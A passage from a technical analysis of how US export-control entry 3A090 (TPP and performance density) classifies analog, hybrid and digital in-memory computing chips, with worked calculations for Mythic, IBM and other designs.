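The chip's TPP is 991 if everything counts, and 320 if 3A090 covers only the digital units. Both figures are below 1,600, but the choice of what to count can affect how a larger chip is classified. A datacenter chip with five times as many arrays and five such digital blocks has a TPP of 4,955 if everything counts, which puts it in 3A090.a. If only the digital blocks count, its TPP is 1,600, and its classification depends on performance density.

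The exporter has to multiply each rate by its own bit length before adding the results. Adding the two rates first and multiplying by the longer bit length would give 103.9 × 16 = 1,662, which is above the lowest threshold. That method would treat the analog arrays as 16-bit hardware because the chip also has a 16-bit unit.

Other digital circuits add little or nothing to the chip's TPP. A circuit that only replaces negative numbers with 0 performs no multiply-accumulates, so it adds nothing. A small control processor with one 32-bit multiplier running at 1 gigahertz adds 0.064.

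The sum counts every unit as running at once, which is hard to achieve. Some processors assign whole layers of a network to either analog or digital cores, according to *PACiM* (2024). Others send the calculations most sensitive to error to the digital side. Chen and colleagues note that such chips need complex scheduling to balance the load. If the digital block could start only when the arrays had finished, and each took half the time, the chip would average half its peak, but its TPP would still be 991.

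Designers would like to use fewer converters between the analog and digital circuits. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) describes an ideal accelerator that keeps the results of each layer in analog form and converts only the final output. The inputs to its middle layers would be voltages or currents that had never been digital numbers, so an exporter would have no converter on those inputs from which to read a bit length. The exporter would have to rely on the weights or on the DACs at the first layer instead.

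### Splitting one multiplication by bits

A multi-bit multiplication can be written as a sum of one-bit products, in which the product of input bit *j* and weight bit *k* has a place value of 2^(j+k) (Yoshioka, Ando and colleagues, 2024, *A Review of SRAM-based Compute-in-Memory Circuits*). An error in a product with a high place value changes the result much more than an error in one with a low place value. Some designers therefore compute the high-place products digitally, without error, and use more efficient analog circuits for the low-place ones.

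Konno, Liu and colleagues (2025) built and measured a circuit of this kind, described in *A 28nm 1.80Mb/mm2 Digital/Analog Hybrid SRAM-CIM Macro Using 2D-Weighted Capacitor Array*. Its 8-bit numbers have one sign bit and seven bits of magnitude, so each multiplication has 7 × 7 = 49 one-bit products. Digital logic handles the three with the highest place values, and an array of capacitors handles the rest. The largest of the three has a place value of 64 × 64 = 4,096, and the other two have 2,048 each. Together they make up 8,192, or about half, of the largest possible product, 127 × 127 = 16,129.

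For an input of 100 and a weight of 90, the calculation runs as follows:

1. The digital logic looks at the top two magnitude bits of each number. The input contains a 64 and a 32, and the weight contains a 64 but no 32. The logic adds 64 × 64 and 32 × 64 to get 6,144.
2. The capacitors, whose sizes match the place values, produce a charge for the remaining 2,856.
3. The circuit does the same for 15 other pairs of numbers. It adds the digital parts in logic and the analog parts as charge.
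4. A 7-bit ADC converts the total charge into a number.
5. A digital adder combines the two totals into an 8-bit result, which keeps only the highest bits of the sum.

If the analog part were wrong by 2 percent, the product of 100 and 90 would be off by 57. An all-analog multiplication with the same relative error would be off by 180. Because analog errors affect the result less in the hybrid design, Konno and colleagues could use capacitors about one-fortieth the size of the smallest the foundry supplies. They measured a root-mean-square error of 0.435 percent, which they describe as the lowest among comparable prototypes, and an energy efficiency of 35.0 TOPS per watt.

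It is not obvious whether this circuit performs one 8-bit operation or two shorter ones. If the reference chip split its multiplications in the same way and kept its rate of 83.9 TOPS, counting them as single 8-bit operations would give a TPP of 671. The digital part uses only the sign and top two bits of each number, so its bit length would be 3. The analog part still needs all 8 bits, because it handles products such as the highest input bit times the lowest weight bit. Counting the two parts separately would therefore raise the TPP to 252 + 671 = 923.

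Each multiplication seems better described as one 8-bit operation, because the circuit always combines the analog and digital parts before it outputs a result, and BIS's worked example counts finished multiplications. Counting only the digital part would give a TPP of 252, but that part covers just three of the 49 one-bit products and has no use without the others.

The boundary between the analog and digital parts can also move. The circuit in *OSA-HCIM* (2023) first computes a few of the highest-order one-bit products to estimate how much a result matters, then sets the boundary accordingly. If the two parts were counted separately, their bit lengths would change from one calculation to the next, even though the bit length of the finished multiplication would stay the same.

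### How iterative refinement works

Iterative refinement gets a precise answer from an imprecise solver by repeatedly correcting the remaining error. It applies to equations of the form Ax = b, where A is a known matrix, b is a known vector and x is the vector to find. *Mixed Precision General Alternating-Direction Implicit Method for Solving Large Sparse Linear Systems* (2025) sets out three steps, each of which can use a different precision:

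1. Compute the residual, b − Ax, precisely. It measures how far the current estimate is from satisfying the equation.
2. Solve the equation again, roughly, with the residual in place of b. The result is a correction.
3. Add the correction to the estimate and repeat.

The method also works with single numbers. To solve 3x = 10, a precise circuit would multiply 10 by one third. Suppose the analog circuit multiplies by 0.3 instead, an error of 10 percent. The first estimate is 0.

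| Round | Residual | Correction (residual × 0.3) | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 3.33 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 3.333 |

Each round adds a correct digit, although the analog circuit never becomes more accurate. But the residual has to be precise. If the chip rounded 3x to two decimal places, it would compute 3 × 3.333 as 10.00 after the fourth round, find a residual of 0 and stop improving. *Continuous-time nonlinear closed-loop in-memory computing for high-accuracy massive MIMO detection* (Mannocci, Pedretti and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations of a much larger problem in which the precision of the residual also limited the final accuracy, while the analog solver affected only the number of rounds.

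Refinement fails if the analog solver is too inaccurate. With a multiplier of 0.7 instead of 0.3, the first estimate would be 7, the residual would be −11, and the error would grow every round. Some matrices amplify small errors in the cells' conductances, and Ulmann and colleagues note that such matrices may need extra preparation before refinement works.

In most hybrid solvers, digital circuits compute the residual and analog arrays supply only the rough solution, according to *Noise-Adaptive Analog-Digital Preconditioning* (2026).

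### The Peking University solver

A team led by Sun Zhong at Peking University used analog arrays for both jobs. The team published its resistive-memory solver in *Nature Electronics* in October 2025. ENTECH Online's *Revolutionizing Matrix Solving* describes the design as a fast, low-precision matrix inversion followed by repeated high-precision multiplications that use bit slicing.

Unlike an ordinary crossbar, the inversion circuit has a feedback loop. The cells' conductances represent the matrix A, and input currents represent b. Amplifiers sense the current on each row and feed voltages back to the columns. The voltages change until the currents on every row cancel, at which point the voltages represent the solution x. Ulmann, Sun and colleagues say that ADCs of 4 to 8 bits are enough for such solvers, because slicing and refinement supply the rest of the precision.

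In the experiments, the team used cells that hold 3 bits each and solved equations with 16 × 16 matrices to 24-bit fixed-point precision, or about one part in 17 million. For larger matrices, the team has BlockAMC, a method that Pan, Zuo and colleagues introduced in *BlockAMC* (2024). It divides a matrix into blocks that fit the arrays and works through them in sequence.

The speed claims are projections. According to Peking University's *China’s analogue AI chip could work 1,000 times faster than Nvidia GPU* (2025), with future improvements the approach "could" offer 1,000 times the throughput and 100 times the energy efficiency of leading digital processors at the same precision. Some press coverage omitted the need for future improvements. TMTPost (2025), for example, reports that the chip "achieves" 100 to 1,000 times the throughput and efficiency of GPUs.

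Mannocci and colleagues estimated a much smaller advantage for one application, separating the radio signals that many users send to a base station at once. They rescaled published results to a common task with 64 users, which gave 1.55 gigabits per second for the Peking University solver and 1.38 for a specialized digital chip. The solver used about a third of the digital chip's energy per bit, but its throughput per square millimetre was about 150 times lower. These figures are also projections, from a team with a competing design, and a chip built for one task is harder to outperform than a GPU.

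### Counting the steps or the final answer

An exporter might take the bit length of a refining chip from its analog steps or from its final answer, and the rate has to match that choice. Suppose the reference chip's arrays could also solve equations, that each step takes 100 nanoseconds and uses 8-bit numbers, and that the final answer has 24 bits. The following figures leave out the work of computing residuals.

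| What the exporter counts | TOPS | Bit length | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step | 83.9 | 8 | 671 |
| Final answers, if each takes 3 rounds | 28.0 | 24 | 671 |
| Final answers, if each takes 8 rounds | 10.5 | 24 | 252 |
| Each step, with the bit length of the final answer | 83.9 | 24 | 2,013 |

Three rounds are enough if each adds 8 correct bits, but eight are needed if each adds one decimal digit, as in the example above. The last row would take the chip past 1600, but it is a mistake because it combines the fast rate of the steps with the long bit length of the answer.

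BIS's definition favours counting the individual steps rather than the final answers, because bit length is measured at the inputs to a multiplication, and the 24-bit answer builds up through additions. The number of rounds also depends on the matrix, so a rate based on final answers would vary from one problem to the next.

The multiplications that produce the residual differ because their inputs really are long. If a digital unit performs them at 24 bits and 5 TOPS, it adds 120 to the chip's TPP. If the analog arrays build each 24-bit product from nine 8-bit products, as bit slicing requires, they complete 9.3 TOPS at 24 bits, for a TPP of 224. The arrays' TPP would still be 671 if users could also run them at 8 bits, since BIS uses the highest value.

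Making a hybrid design more precise slows it down. Mannocci and colleagues project that their proposed design would reach 3.6 gigabits per second with a single analog pass, with about one bit in ten wrong. With refinement, fewer than one bit in a thousand would be wrong, but the rate would fall to 1 gigabit per second, and either speed could fairly appear on a datasheet.

Multiply-accumulates are also harder to count in a solver. Once the voltages in a 256 × 256 array have settled, each of its 65,536 cells is multiplying one voltage by one conductance. A digital processor using elimination, the standard method, would need about 256³ ÷ 3, or 5.6 million, multiply-accumulates to solve the same equation. If the maker advertised the digital equivalent, the chip's rate would look 85 times higher, and its TPP would rise from 671 to about 57,000. The physical count seems right, because the formula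 counts the multiply-accumulates a chip performs, not those it makes unnecessary. But BIS assumes that the rate is the highest value the manufacturer claims, so advertising equivalent operations could make a maker's chips harder to export.

### Fully digital in-memory chips

Some in-memory chips do all their arithmetic digitally. They store weights in SRAM, multiply bits with logic gates beside the cells, and add the products in a tree of digital adders. Yoshioka and colleagues describe one such design that multiplies 12-bit integers and another that handles a 16-bit floating-point format, so the bit lengths in the formula are 12 and 16. Exporters of these chips don't have to consider converters, noise or drift, and there is little doubt that the chips have a digital processing unit.

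The formula also works for circuits that change precision. The circuit in *SLICE-CiM* (2026) multiplies 8-bit numbers by 8-bit, 4-bit or 2-bit numbers. Its peak efficiency is 31 TOPS per watt in the 8-bit mode at 1.2 volts and 455 TOPS per watt in the 2-bit mode at 0.8 volts. The bit length is 8 in every mode because one input always has 8 bits, so the TPP differs between modes only if the number of operations per second does.

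*Balancing FP8 Computation Accuracy and Efficiency on Digital CIM* (2026) describes a chip that accepts 8-bit floating-point numbers but varies how many bits it keeps when it aligns them to a common scale. The declared format still gives the exporter a definite bit length to start from, which a conductance does not.

Many digital in-memory computing chips feed in their inputs one bit at a time, so the exporter still has to decide whether to count single steps or finished multiplications. Rojkov and colleagues note that the energy of digital in-memory computing grows with the square of the precision. Halving the bit length of both inputs could therefore allow four times as many operations for the same power. A chip that ran at 100 TOPS on 8-bit numbers and 400 TOPS on 4-bit numbers would have a TPP of 800 in its 8-bit mode and 1,600 in its 4-bit mode.

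Digital chips are not always more accurate. Yoshioka and colleagues cite a digital design that replaces some of its adders with simpler gates. The design needs about half as many transistors but has a root-mean-square error of 6.7 percent. The hybrid circuit that Konno and colleagues measured had an error of 0.435 percent, although the two tests may not be directly comparable.

### Which divisions of work lower the score

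A designer can lower a chip's TPP by sizing the digital block to its workload, since idle hardware counts in full. Suppose a network needs one digital operation for every 20 on the analog arrays. The arrays' 83.9 TOPS would then keep only 4.2 TOPS of digital hardware busy. Replacing the 20 TOPS block with a 5 TOPS block would lower the chip's TPP from 991 to 751 without slowing that network. A network with more attention would run more slowly, so the smaller block suits chips with a narrow purpose.

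Moving work from digital units to analog arrays lowers a chip's TPP only if the analog arrays do not count. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* proposes computing attention in analog too, in cells that the chip rewrites as the data change. If that worked well enough to replace the digital block, the reference chip could do the same job with no digital multipliers, and its TPP would fall from 320 to 0 if only digital units count. If everything counts, the new arrays would add to the total, and the designer would gain nothing unless the chip no longer had any digital processing unit.

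Moving the digital block to a separate chip would leave the analog chip with a TPP of 671. That reduction could disappear if both chips are on the same board, because CSET interprets the regulations' definition of "integrated circuit" as broad enough to include several packages on a board. Running the attention computation on a host computer on another board would avoid that problem, but data would have to travel between the boards at every layer, which could cancel out much of the speed that the analog arrays provide.

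Shortening the digital block's numbers from 16 bits to 8 halves its TPP if the rate stays at 20 TOPS. But digital hardware can often run twice as fast at half the bit length, which would keep the block's TPP at 320. Splitting each multiplication between digital and analog circuits saves energy but doesn't change the TPP at a given rate, because the finished operation has the same bit length.

Iterative refinement produces the largest gap between score and precision, since a chip rated on 8-bit steps can deliver 24-bit answers. It is of little use for running neural networks, because it checks answers by multiplying. Multiplication is the very operation a neural network needs computed, so an exact check would mean redoing all the work at high precision. Training could benefit more. Ulmann and colleagues report that researchers have used analog inversion circuits to speed up second-order training,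 which solves matrix equations to choose better adjustments to a network's weights.

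## How die area and manufacturing process affect the result

Whether 3A090 covers a datacenter chip with a TPP between 1600 and 4800 depends on the chip's performance density, which is TPP divided by the applicable die area. The applicable die area depends on the manufacturing process as well as the chip's size, and it may be zero for many analog in-memory chips.

### Why BIS added a density test

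The 2022 version of 3A090 had no density test, so a buyer could replace one restricted chip with several smaller ones. CSET thinks officials had this workaround in mind when they added the test in 2023.

Performance density makes it harder to avoid 3A090.a by cutting a chip into pieces, because TPP and area fall together. A hypothetical chip with a TPP of 4800 and an area of 800 square millimetres has a density of 6. Half of it would have a TPP of 2400, an area of 400 square millimetres and the same density, so 3A090.a would still cover it. A third, with a TPP of 1600, would also be covered. A quarter, with a TPP of 1200, would not be, but four quarters on one board would count together again.

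A designer can lower the density by making the die larger. A chip with a TPP of 2000 moves from 3A090.a to 3A090.b once its area exceeds about 338 square millimetres, and above 625 it falls under neither paragraph. For a digital chip this is an expensive way to avoid a license, since larger dies cost more and are more likely to contain defects. Analog chips may get some of this reduction anyway, because their converters take up so much space.

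### Which dies count

A die is a single piece of silicon, and a packaged chip can contain several. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines the applicable die area as "all die area of logic dies" made on a process with non-planar transistors. In a planar transistor, current flows through a flat channel under the gate, the electrode that switches the current on and off. In the most common non-planar type, the FinFET, the channel is a raised fin, and the gate wraps around three sides of it. Most foundries switched to FinFETs around the 16/14 nanometre node.

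Leaving planar dies out of the area probably prevents designers from lowering the performance density by adding cheap silicon. A FinFET die with a TPP of 2000 and an area of 200 square millimetres has a performance density of 10. If planar dies counted, adding a 600-square-millimetre one to the package would lower the density to 2.5 and take the chip out of 3A090.

The same exclusion can work against analog chips. Suppose a datacenter chip combines two dies in one package:

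| Die | Process | Area (mm²) | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analog arrays | Planar | 400 | 1,500 |
| Digital block | FinFET | 50 | 300 |
| Whole package | | 450, of which 50 counts | 1,800 |

If the analog arrays count towards TPP, the performance density is 1,800 ÷ 50 = 36, which puts the chip in 3A090.a. The density is this high because the digital die provides only a sixth of the performance but is the only die whose area counts. Dividing by all 450 square millimetres would give 4 and put the chip in 3A090.b.

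### Chips with no applicable area

Analog designers often use planar processes because those processes offer the memory cells they need. Programming a flash cell, for example, takes a higher voltage than the smallest transistors can withstand, so foundries mostly offer flash alongside logic on older processes. If every die in a chip is planar, the applicable die area is zero, so the performance density (TPP divided by that area) is undefined.

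The 2025 text of 3A090 has no provision for this case, and BIS does not appear to have published guidance on it. There are at least three ways to treat such a chip:

- **No density:** the chip cannot meet any test that requires a density, so only the TPP threshold of 4800 applies.
- **Unlimited density:** the ratio grows without limit as the area shrinks, so a chip with no applicable area exceeds 5.92.
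- **Physical area:** the exporter divides by the actual size of the planar dies.

The treatments give different results for planar datacenter chips with a TPP of at least 1600 but below 4800. The table assumes a total die area of 500 square millimetres.

| TPP | No density | Unlimited density | Physical area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| 2,000 | Outside | 3A090.a | 3A090.b (density 4) |
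| 3,000 | Outside | 3A090.a | 3A090.a (density 6) |
| 4,800 | 3A090.a | 3A090.a | 3A090.a |

The physical-area treatment is the hardest to reconcile with the definition, which expressly limits the area to non-planar dies. The unlimited-density treatment at least avoids a sudden change in control status when the non-planar area reaches zero. A chip with a TPP of 2000 and 1 square millimetre of FinFET logic has a density of 2000 and is in 3A090.a, so it seems odd for the chip to escape control once that square millimetre is removed.

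The no-density treatment still seems the best of the three. A chip must have a density "of 5.92 or more" to fall under 3A090.a.2, and an undefined ratio has no value to compare with that threshold. This treatment also fits the test's purpose of singling out modern chips, whereas treating the oldest processes as infinitely dense would defeat it. BIS's 2025 rule for foundries adds some support, because it generally targets logic chips at the 16/14 nanometre node or below, or with non-planar transistors. BIS would have had little reason to leave older planar chips out of that rule if it considered them the densest.

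However, an exporter who relies on this treatment takes a risk. Under the unlimited-density treatment, a planar datacenter chip with a TPP of 2000 would be in 3A090.a and could not use the license exception for datacenter chips in 3A090.b. An application to ship it to China might still get case-by-case review, because the policy of the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) limits TPP and memory bandwidth but not density.

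The treatment does not affect the classification of the reference chip, because its TPP is 671. A chip with three times as many arrays would have a TPP of 2,013, and if it were made on a planar process, its classification would depend on the treatment. The way the exporter counts operations can also make the classification depend on the treatment. The version with 2-bit input steps and 8-bit cells reaches a TPP of 2,684 if the exporter counts each step.

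### Whether an array of memory cells is a logic die

Only logic dies count toward the applicable area, but most of an analog in-memory die may be memory cells. BIS has not defined "logic die". If an in-memory die counts as a memory die instead, its applicable area is zero even on a FinFET process, and the ratio is again undefined.

Elsewhere in the regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security gives separate criteria for advanced logic chips, NAND flash and DRAM. These three categories may not cover every chip, so an analog array of phase-change cells or capacitors is not necessarily logic just because it is neither NAND nor DRAM.

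A better comparison is a note on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM beside many AI processors. Paragraph 3A090.c controls this memory but does not cover a package that combines it with a logic chip if the package's "dominant function" is processing. By that standard, an analog in-memory die is logic, because buyers want it for multiplication, not storage. Ordinary processors aren't considered memory dies either, even though SRAM takes up much of their area.

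The whole area of a logic die counts, including the cells. For example, if a FinFET die has a TPP of 2000 and an area of 400 square millimetres, 300 of them taken up by arrays, its performance density is 5, which puts the chip in 3A090.b. Because the rule counts "all die area", the density can't be calculated from only the 100 square millimetres of converters and digital circuits, which would give 20.

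### The reference chip on a FinFET process

If the reference chip were a single FinFET die of 150 square millimetres, its density would be 671 ÷ 150, or about 4.5. That is within the range for 3A090.b, but the entry does not cover the chip because every density test also requires a TPP of at least 1600. The next table shows how area affects the result at higher TPPs, assuming the maker sells the chips for datacenters.

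| Arrays | Die area (mm²) | TPP | Density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 150 | 671 | 4.5 | Outside |
| 64 | 50 | 671 | 13.4 | Outside |
| 192 | 320 | 2,013 | 6.3 | 3A090.a |
| 192 | 450 | 2,013 | 4.5 | 3A090.b |
| 192 | 700 | 2,013 | 2.9 | Outside |

Three of the original chips on one board would also have a TPP of 2,013 and an area of 450 square millimetres, so they would get the same result as the single larger die.

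Adding ADCs raises TPP but can lower performance density. Suppose the ADCs occupy 60 of the reference chip's 150 square millimetres, with eight columns sharing each one. Giving every column its own ADC would raise the TPP to 2,237, as calculated earlier, but the ADCs would then occupy 480 square millimetres and the die would grow to 570. Performance density would fall from 4.5 to 3.9, but the chip would still move into 3A090.b because its TPP would exceed 1600.

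### The presumption that binds foundries

A foundry that makes chips for other companies may not know how powerful those chips are. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) found that some customers might misstate a chip's performance, that contracts could forbid a foundry from analysing the design, and that performance can be hard to work out even with the design file. BIS therefore wanted measures that manufacturers could check themselves. A foundry always knows which process it used, and it can get the transistor count from the company that packages the chip.

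Since January 2025, the resulting presumption that advanced logic chips are 3A090.a datacenter chips has applied to packaging firms as well as foundries. It covers even a camera chip with a TPP of 100. It does not apply to other exporters or to planar chips made at older nodes, so many flash-based analog designs fall outside it.

A foundry or packaging firm can overcome the presumption by relying on a datasheet from an approved or authorized designer, or with a transistor count below BIS's limit. For the second option, the company that packages the chip must confirm the count. That company can be the foundry itself, if it packages the chip outside Macau and the D:5 countries, or a packaging firm on BIS's approved list.

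For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit of 30 billion transistors rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. The 2025 text gives no higher limit for 2028, which looks like an oversight. Read literally, another passage in the same note would make foundries presume that chips with *fewer* than 30 billion transistors are in 3A090.a. BIS's explanation of the rule refers to chips that exceed the limit, so this is probably a drafting mistake too.

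### How foundries estimate the transistor count

BIS allows two methods for counting transistors. The simpler one multiplies the die area by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. The other uses standard design software to count the transistors, including passive ones, in the layout file. Either way, the foundry adds up the counts for all the logic dies in the package that meet the process test.

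The simpler method can greatly overstate an analog chip's transistor count. If a process fits 30 million transistors into a square millimetre, the method gives 4.5 billion for the reference chip's 150 square millimetres. But if each 8-bit weight is stored in eight one-bit cells of ten transistors each, the 4,194,304 weights need about 336 million transistors. Another 500 million for the converters and digital circuits would bring the total to about 0.8 billion. Much of the remaining area might hold capacitors and wiring.

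The difference could matter for a larger chip on a denser process. For a chip with 192 arrays, an area of 450 square millimetres and a density of 150 million transistors per square millimetre, the simpler method gives 67.5 billion transistors, more than twice the limit. A count from the layout would give about 2.5 billion. The foundry might need the designer's permission to make that count if their contract restricts access to the design.

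A low transistor count does not guarantee a low TPP. The version of the reference chip with 1-bit input steps and 8-bit cells has a TPP of 5,369 if each step counts as a multiplication. With 4.5 billion transistors or fewer, it would still easily pass the foundry's test. The test suits digital chips, where more multiplications generally require more transistors, but an analog cell can multiply by an 8-bit weight with a single transistor and a memory element. Passing the test only removes the foundry's presumption, so a designer who later exports the chip must still work out its TPP.

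### Why the designer's reading matters

The datasheet route relies on the designer's figures, which depend on how the designer interprets the formula. Two honest designers could state TPPs of 671 and 5,369 for the same bit-serial chip. BIS vets designers for their export-control compliance record, their ownership and the risk that chips will be diverted. That vetting can give a foundry confidence that a designer is truthful, but not that the designer has counted the right operations.

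The initial list of approved designers from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) included IBM but not Mythic or EnCharge. A company not on the list can qualify as an authorized designer if it is headquartered in Taiwan or in a country in group A:1 or A:5, has no location or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, and agrees to give the foundry information to pass on to BIS. This status was due to become temporary after April 13, 2026, but *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to December 31, 2026. After that, a designer keeps the status only if it has applied for approval, and only until 180 days after it applied. A designer that applied on December 31 would therefore lose the status on June 29, 2027 if BIS had not approved it by then.

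The datasheet route is now the only one left for some designers. According to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), a South Korean trade report, the November 2026 rule closes both transistor-count routes to designers that are located, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in D:1, D:4 or D:5 countries or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. The rule is meant to stop Chinese-backed companies in Southeast Asia from dividing AI chips into pieces below the transistor limit. An analog start-up in Singapore using a FinFET process would therefore need approved or authorized status to overcome the presumption, even if its chip had only 1 billion transistors.

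## Classifying chips from Mythic, IBM and EnCharge

Mythic, IBM and EnCharge have each published enough about an analog in-memory chip to estimate its TPP. BIS does not appear to have published a ruling on any of these chips, so the classifications here are only calculations from published figures. Unless otherwise noted, they use the highest rate the maker claims and count finished multiplications.

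### Mythic's flash chips

Mythic builds its crossbar arrays from flash cells, which it uses as tunable resistors, according to Mythic's *Analog Computing*.

Mythic's main product so far is the M1076. The company's *M1076 Analog Matrix Processor* (2022) lists 76 tiles, room for 80 million weights and a peak of 25 TOPS. Each tile combines a flash array and its ADCs with a digital subsystem, which Mythic describes as a small 32-bit processor, a vector engine, 64 kilobytes of SRAM and a router that passes data between tiles. An earlier chip, the M1108, which Mythic makes on a 40-nanometre process, has 108 tiles and reaches 35 TOPS.

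The processors and vector engines are digital processing units in any ordinary sense, so the flash arrays count towards TPP on the whole-chip reading of 3A090. The bit length is also fairly clearly 8. IEEE's *Feed Your Mind*, a notice for a talk on the M1076, lists 79.69 million 8-bit weights and 19,456 8-bit ADCs. *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* (Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues, 2022), which compares IBM's chip with several others, also lists 8-bit inputs for a 76-core flash chip that Mythic's founders and colleagues presented in 2022.

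The table assumes that the M1108 uses the same precision.

| | M1076 | M1108 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak TOPS | 25 | 35 |
| TPP at 8 bits | 200 | 280 |
| TPP at 4 bits | 100 | 140 |
| TPP if inputs arrived one bit at a time and every step counted | 1,600 | 2,240 |

The last row is a worst case, since nothing in Mythic's description suggests that these chips feed in their inputs bit by bit. Even in that case, both chips would stay outside 3A090, because Mythic sells them for cameras, drones and other edge devices and their TPP is below 4800. On the digital-only reading, the M1076's vector engines would need a TPP of 1600 by themselves. They would have to run at 200 TOPS at 8 bits, which is eight times the rate of the analog arrays, on a chip that uses 3 to 4 watts.

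Both chips pass the 8 TOPS line in 3A991.p, where bit length plays no part, so that is their likely entry.

Le Gallo and colleagues list a lower peak of 16.6 TOPS for the 76-core M1076, which would give a TPP of 133 instead of 200. BIS assumes the highest rate the manufacturer claims, so the TPP calculation uses 25 TOPS.

Each of the 76 arrays has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, so the chip performs about 159 million operations per round of matrix-vector products. At 25 TOPS, a round takes 6.4 microseconds, 64 times as long as on the hypothetical reference chip. One reason may be that four columns share each ADC.

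### Sixteen chips on a card

Mythic (2021) also announced a PCIe card with up to 16 M1076 chips and 400 TOPS. If BIS rates each chip separately, every chip on the card still has a TPP of 200. CSET interprets TPP as covering everything on the board, which would give the card a TPP of 3,200.

CSET's interpretation rests on the regulations' own broad definition of an integrated circuit, and it is the safer assumption for an exporter. One argument for rating the chips separately is that entry 4A090, which covers computers and assemblies that contain a 3A090 chip, would be partly redundant if every populated board were itself an integrated circuit, but the entry would still be needed for whole computers.

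Mythic presented the card as an edge product, so even a TPP of 3,200 leaves it outside 3A090. If Mythic sold it for datacenters, its performance density would matter, but the card has no applicable die area because its 40-nanometre process is planar. Le Gallo and colleagues give the 76-core chip an area of 190 square millimetres, so 16 of them cover 3,040. Dividing TPP by that physical area instead would give a density of about 1.1, too low for 3A090.a or 3A090.b. The card would fall under 3A090.a only if a chip with no applicable area were treated as having unlimited density.

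### Mythic's next generation

Mythic's next processor, Vanguard, could be much harder to classify. Mythic announced a $125 million funding round in December 2025 and is marketing its new processors for both datacenters and edge devices. According to Mythic's *Analog Era, Scaled Up*, Vanguard will be available in 2027 and will pair an analog die for matrix calculations with a digital die for control and other work. Mythic's *Accelerate AI Innovation Today* lists 24 analog cores for Vanguard and describes a platform that scales from 1 to more than 1,024 chiplets (small dies that work together as one processor).

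Digital processing has become more important to Mythic, which bought Videantis, a German designer of digital processors for cars, in January 2026. Mythic's chief executive, Taner Ozcelik, told Harold (*Mythic and Videantis*, 2026) that matrix multiplication is 95 percent of the problem and that the company needed a partner to handle the other 5 percent without wasting energy.

Mythic does not appear to have published a TOPS figure for a single chiplet. It claims 120 TOPS per watt and says one chiplet running edge AI uses 0.7 watts. Multiplying the two gives 84 TOPS, or a TPP of 672 at 8 bits. This is a rough estimate, because the two figures may describe different conditions. The table shows the resulting totals for chiplets that BIS counts together because they share a package or, on CSET's interpretation, a board.

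| Chiplets | TPP at 8 bits | If designed or marketed for datacenters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 672 | Outside 3A090.a and 3A090.b |
| 3 | 2,016 | Performance density decides |
| 8 | 5,376 | 3A090.a |
| 32 | 21,504 | 3A090.a, and above the TPP limit for case-by-case review of exports to China |

A system of 1,024 chiplets would presumably need many boards, but the November 2026 rule adds up TPP across a whole datacenter. Each system would contribute about 688,000, so at most seventeen would fit within the limit of 12,000,000 for companies based in Macau or a D:5 country.

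The result depends heavily on whether the analog arrays count. If the digital die has just enough capacity for Ozcelik's 5 percent and works with 16-bit numbers, it would run at 4.4 TOPS and have a TPP of about 71. A package could then hold 22 chiplets before its TPP reached 1600 if only the digital die counts, but only two if the arrays count.

The memory cells provide some evidence of bit length. According to Microchip's *Mythic Selects memBrain Technology from Silicon Storage Technology* (2026), Mythic's next products will use flash cells that store up to 8 bits each. If an exporter counts the levels a cell is designed to store, a weight would have up to 8 bits. But with cells this precise, the way inputs arrive has a larger effect on TPP. If Vanguard fed in 8-bit inputs one bit at a time and BIS counted every step, a single chiplet would have a TPP of about 5,376. Microchip describes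 the cell's multiply-accumulate as "single cycle", which could mean a complete multiplication or one step of it.

The manufacturing process could also raise the performance density. Microchip offers the cells on 40- and 28-nanometre foundry processes, which are planar, and plans a 22-nanometre version. If the digital die used FinFETs, only that die's area would count in the performance density calculation. Three chiplets with 20 square millimetres of FinFET logic each would have a density of about 34, above the 5.92 that puts a datacenter chip in 3A090.a. They would need more than 340 square millimetres of such logic in total to fall below that threshold.

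Mythic's marketing probably rules out the exclusion for chips that are not designed or marketed for datacenters. The company advertises Vanguard for enterprise AI, and Microchip's announcement refers to Mythic's use of the cells "at the edge and in the data center". Mythic says its processors do not need fast links to one another like those Nvidia uses between GPUs. CSET names high-bandwidth connections as a sign of a datacenter chip, so their absence suggests the processors are not designed for datacenters, but marketing alone is enough to lose the exclusion.

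A Vanguard package classified under 3A090.a would not qualify for case-by-case review of exports to China, however low its TPP, because Mythic was not yet selling it in January 2026.

### IBM's 64-core research chip

IBM has published much more detailed measurements than Mythic or EnCharge. Le Gallo and colleagues built a chip with 64 arrays, each with 256 rows and 256 columns of phase-change cells. This layout matches the reference chip's, but the times are measured instead of invented. The chip takes 8-bit inputs, returns 8-bit results and covers 144 square millimetres on a 14-nanometre process.

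Inputs reach the array as pulses, with one nanosecond for each step in value. A signed 8-bit number has a magnitude of up to 128, so the longest pulse lasts about 128 nanoseconds. That accounts for nearly all of the 133 nanoseconds the chip needs for a matrix-vector product in its faster mode. The arithmetic is the same as for the reference chip:

2 × 64 × 256 × 256 ÷ 133 nanoseconds = 63.1 TOPS

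In the faster mode, the array handles positive and negative inputs and weights together. A slower mode handles the four sign combinations one at a time, which makes the current measurements more accurate.

| Read mode | Time per product | TOPS | TPP at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster | 133 ns | 63.1 | 505 |
| More precise | 520 ns | 16.1 | 129 |

BIS uses the highest value, so the chip's TPP is 505. That figure is for the faster mode, but Le Gallo and colleagues ran all their accuracy tests in the slower one and left it to later work to make the faster mode precise enough. The official score would therefore be for a mode whose accuracy nobody has reported.

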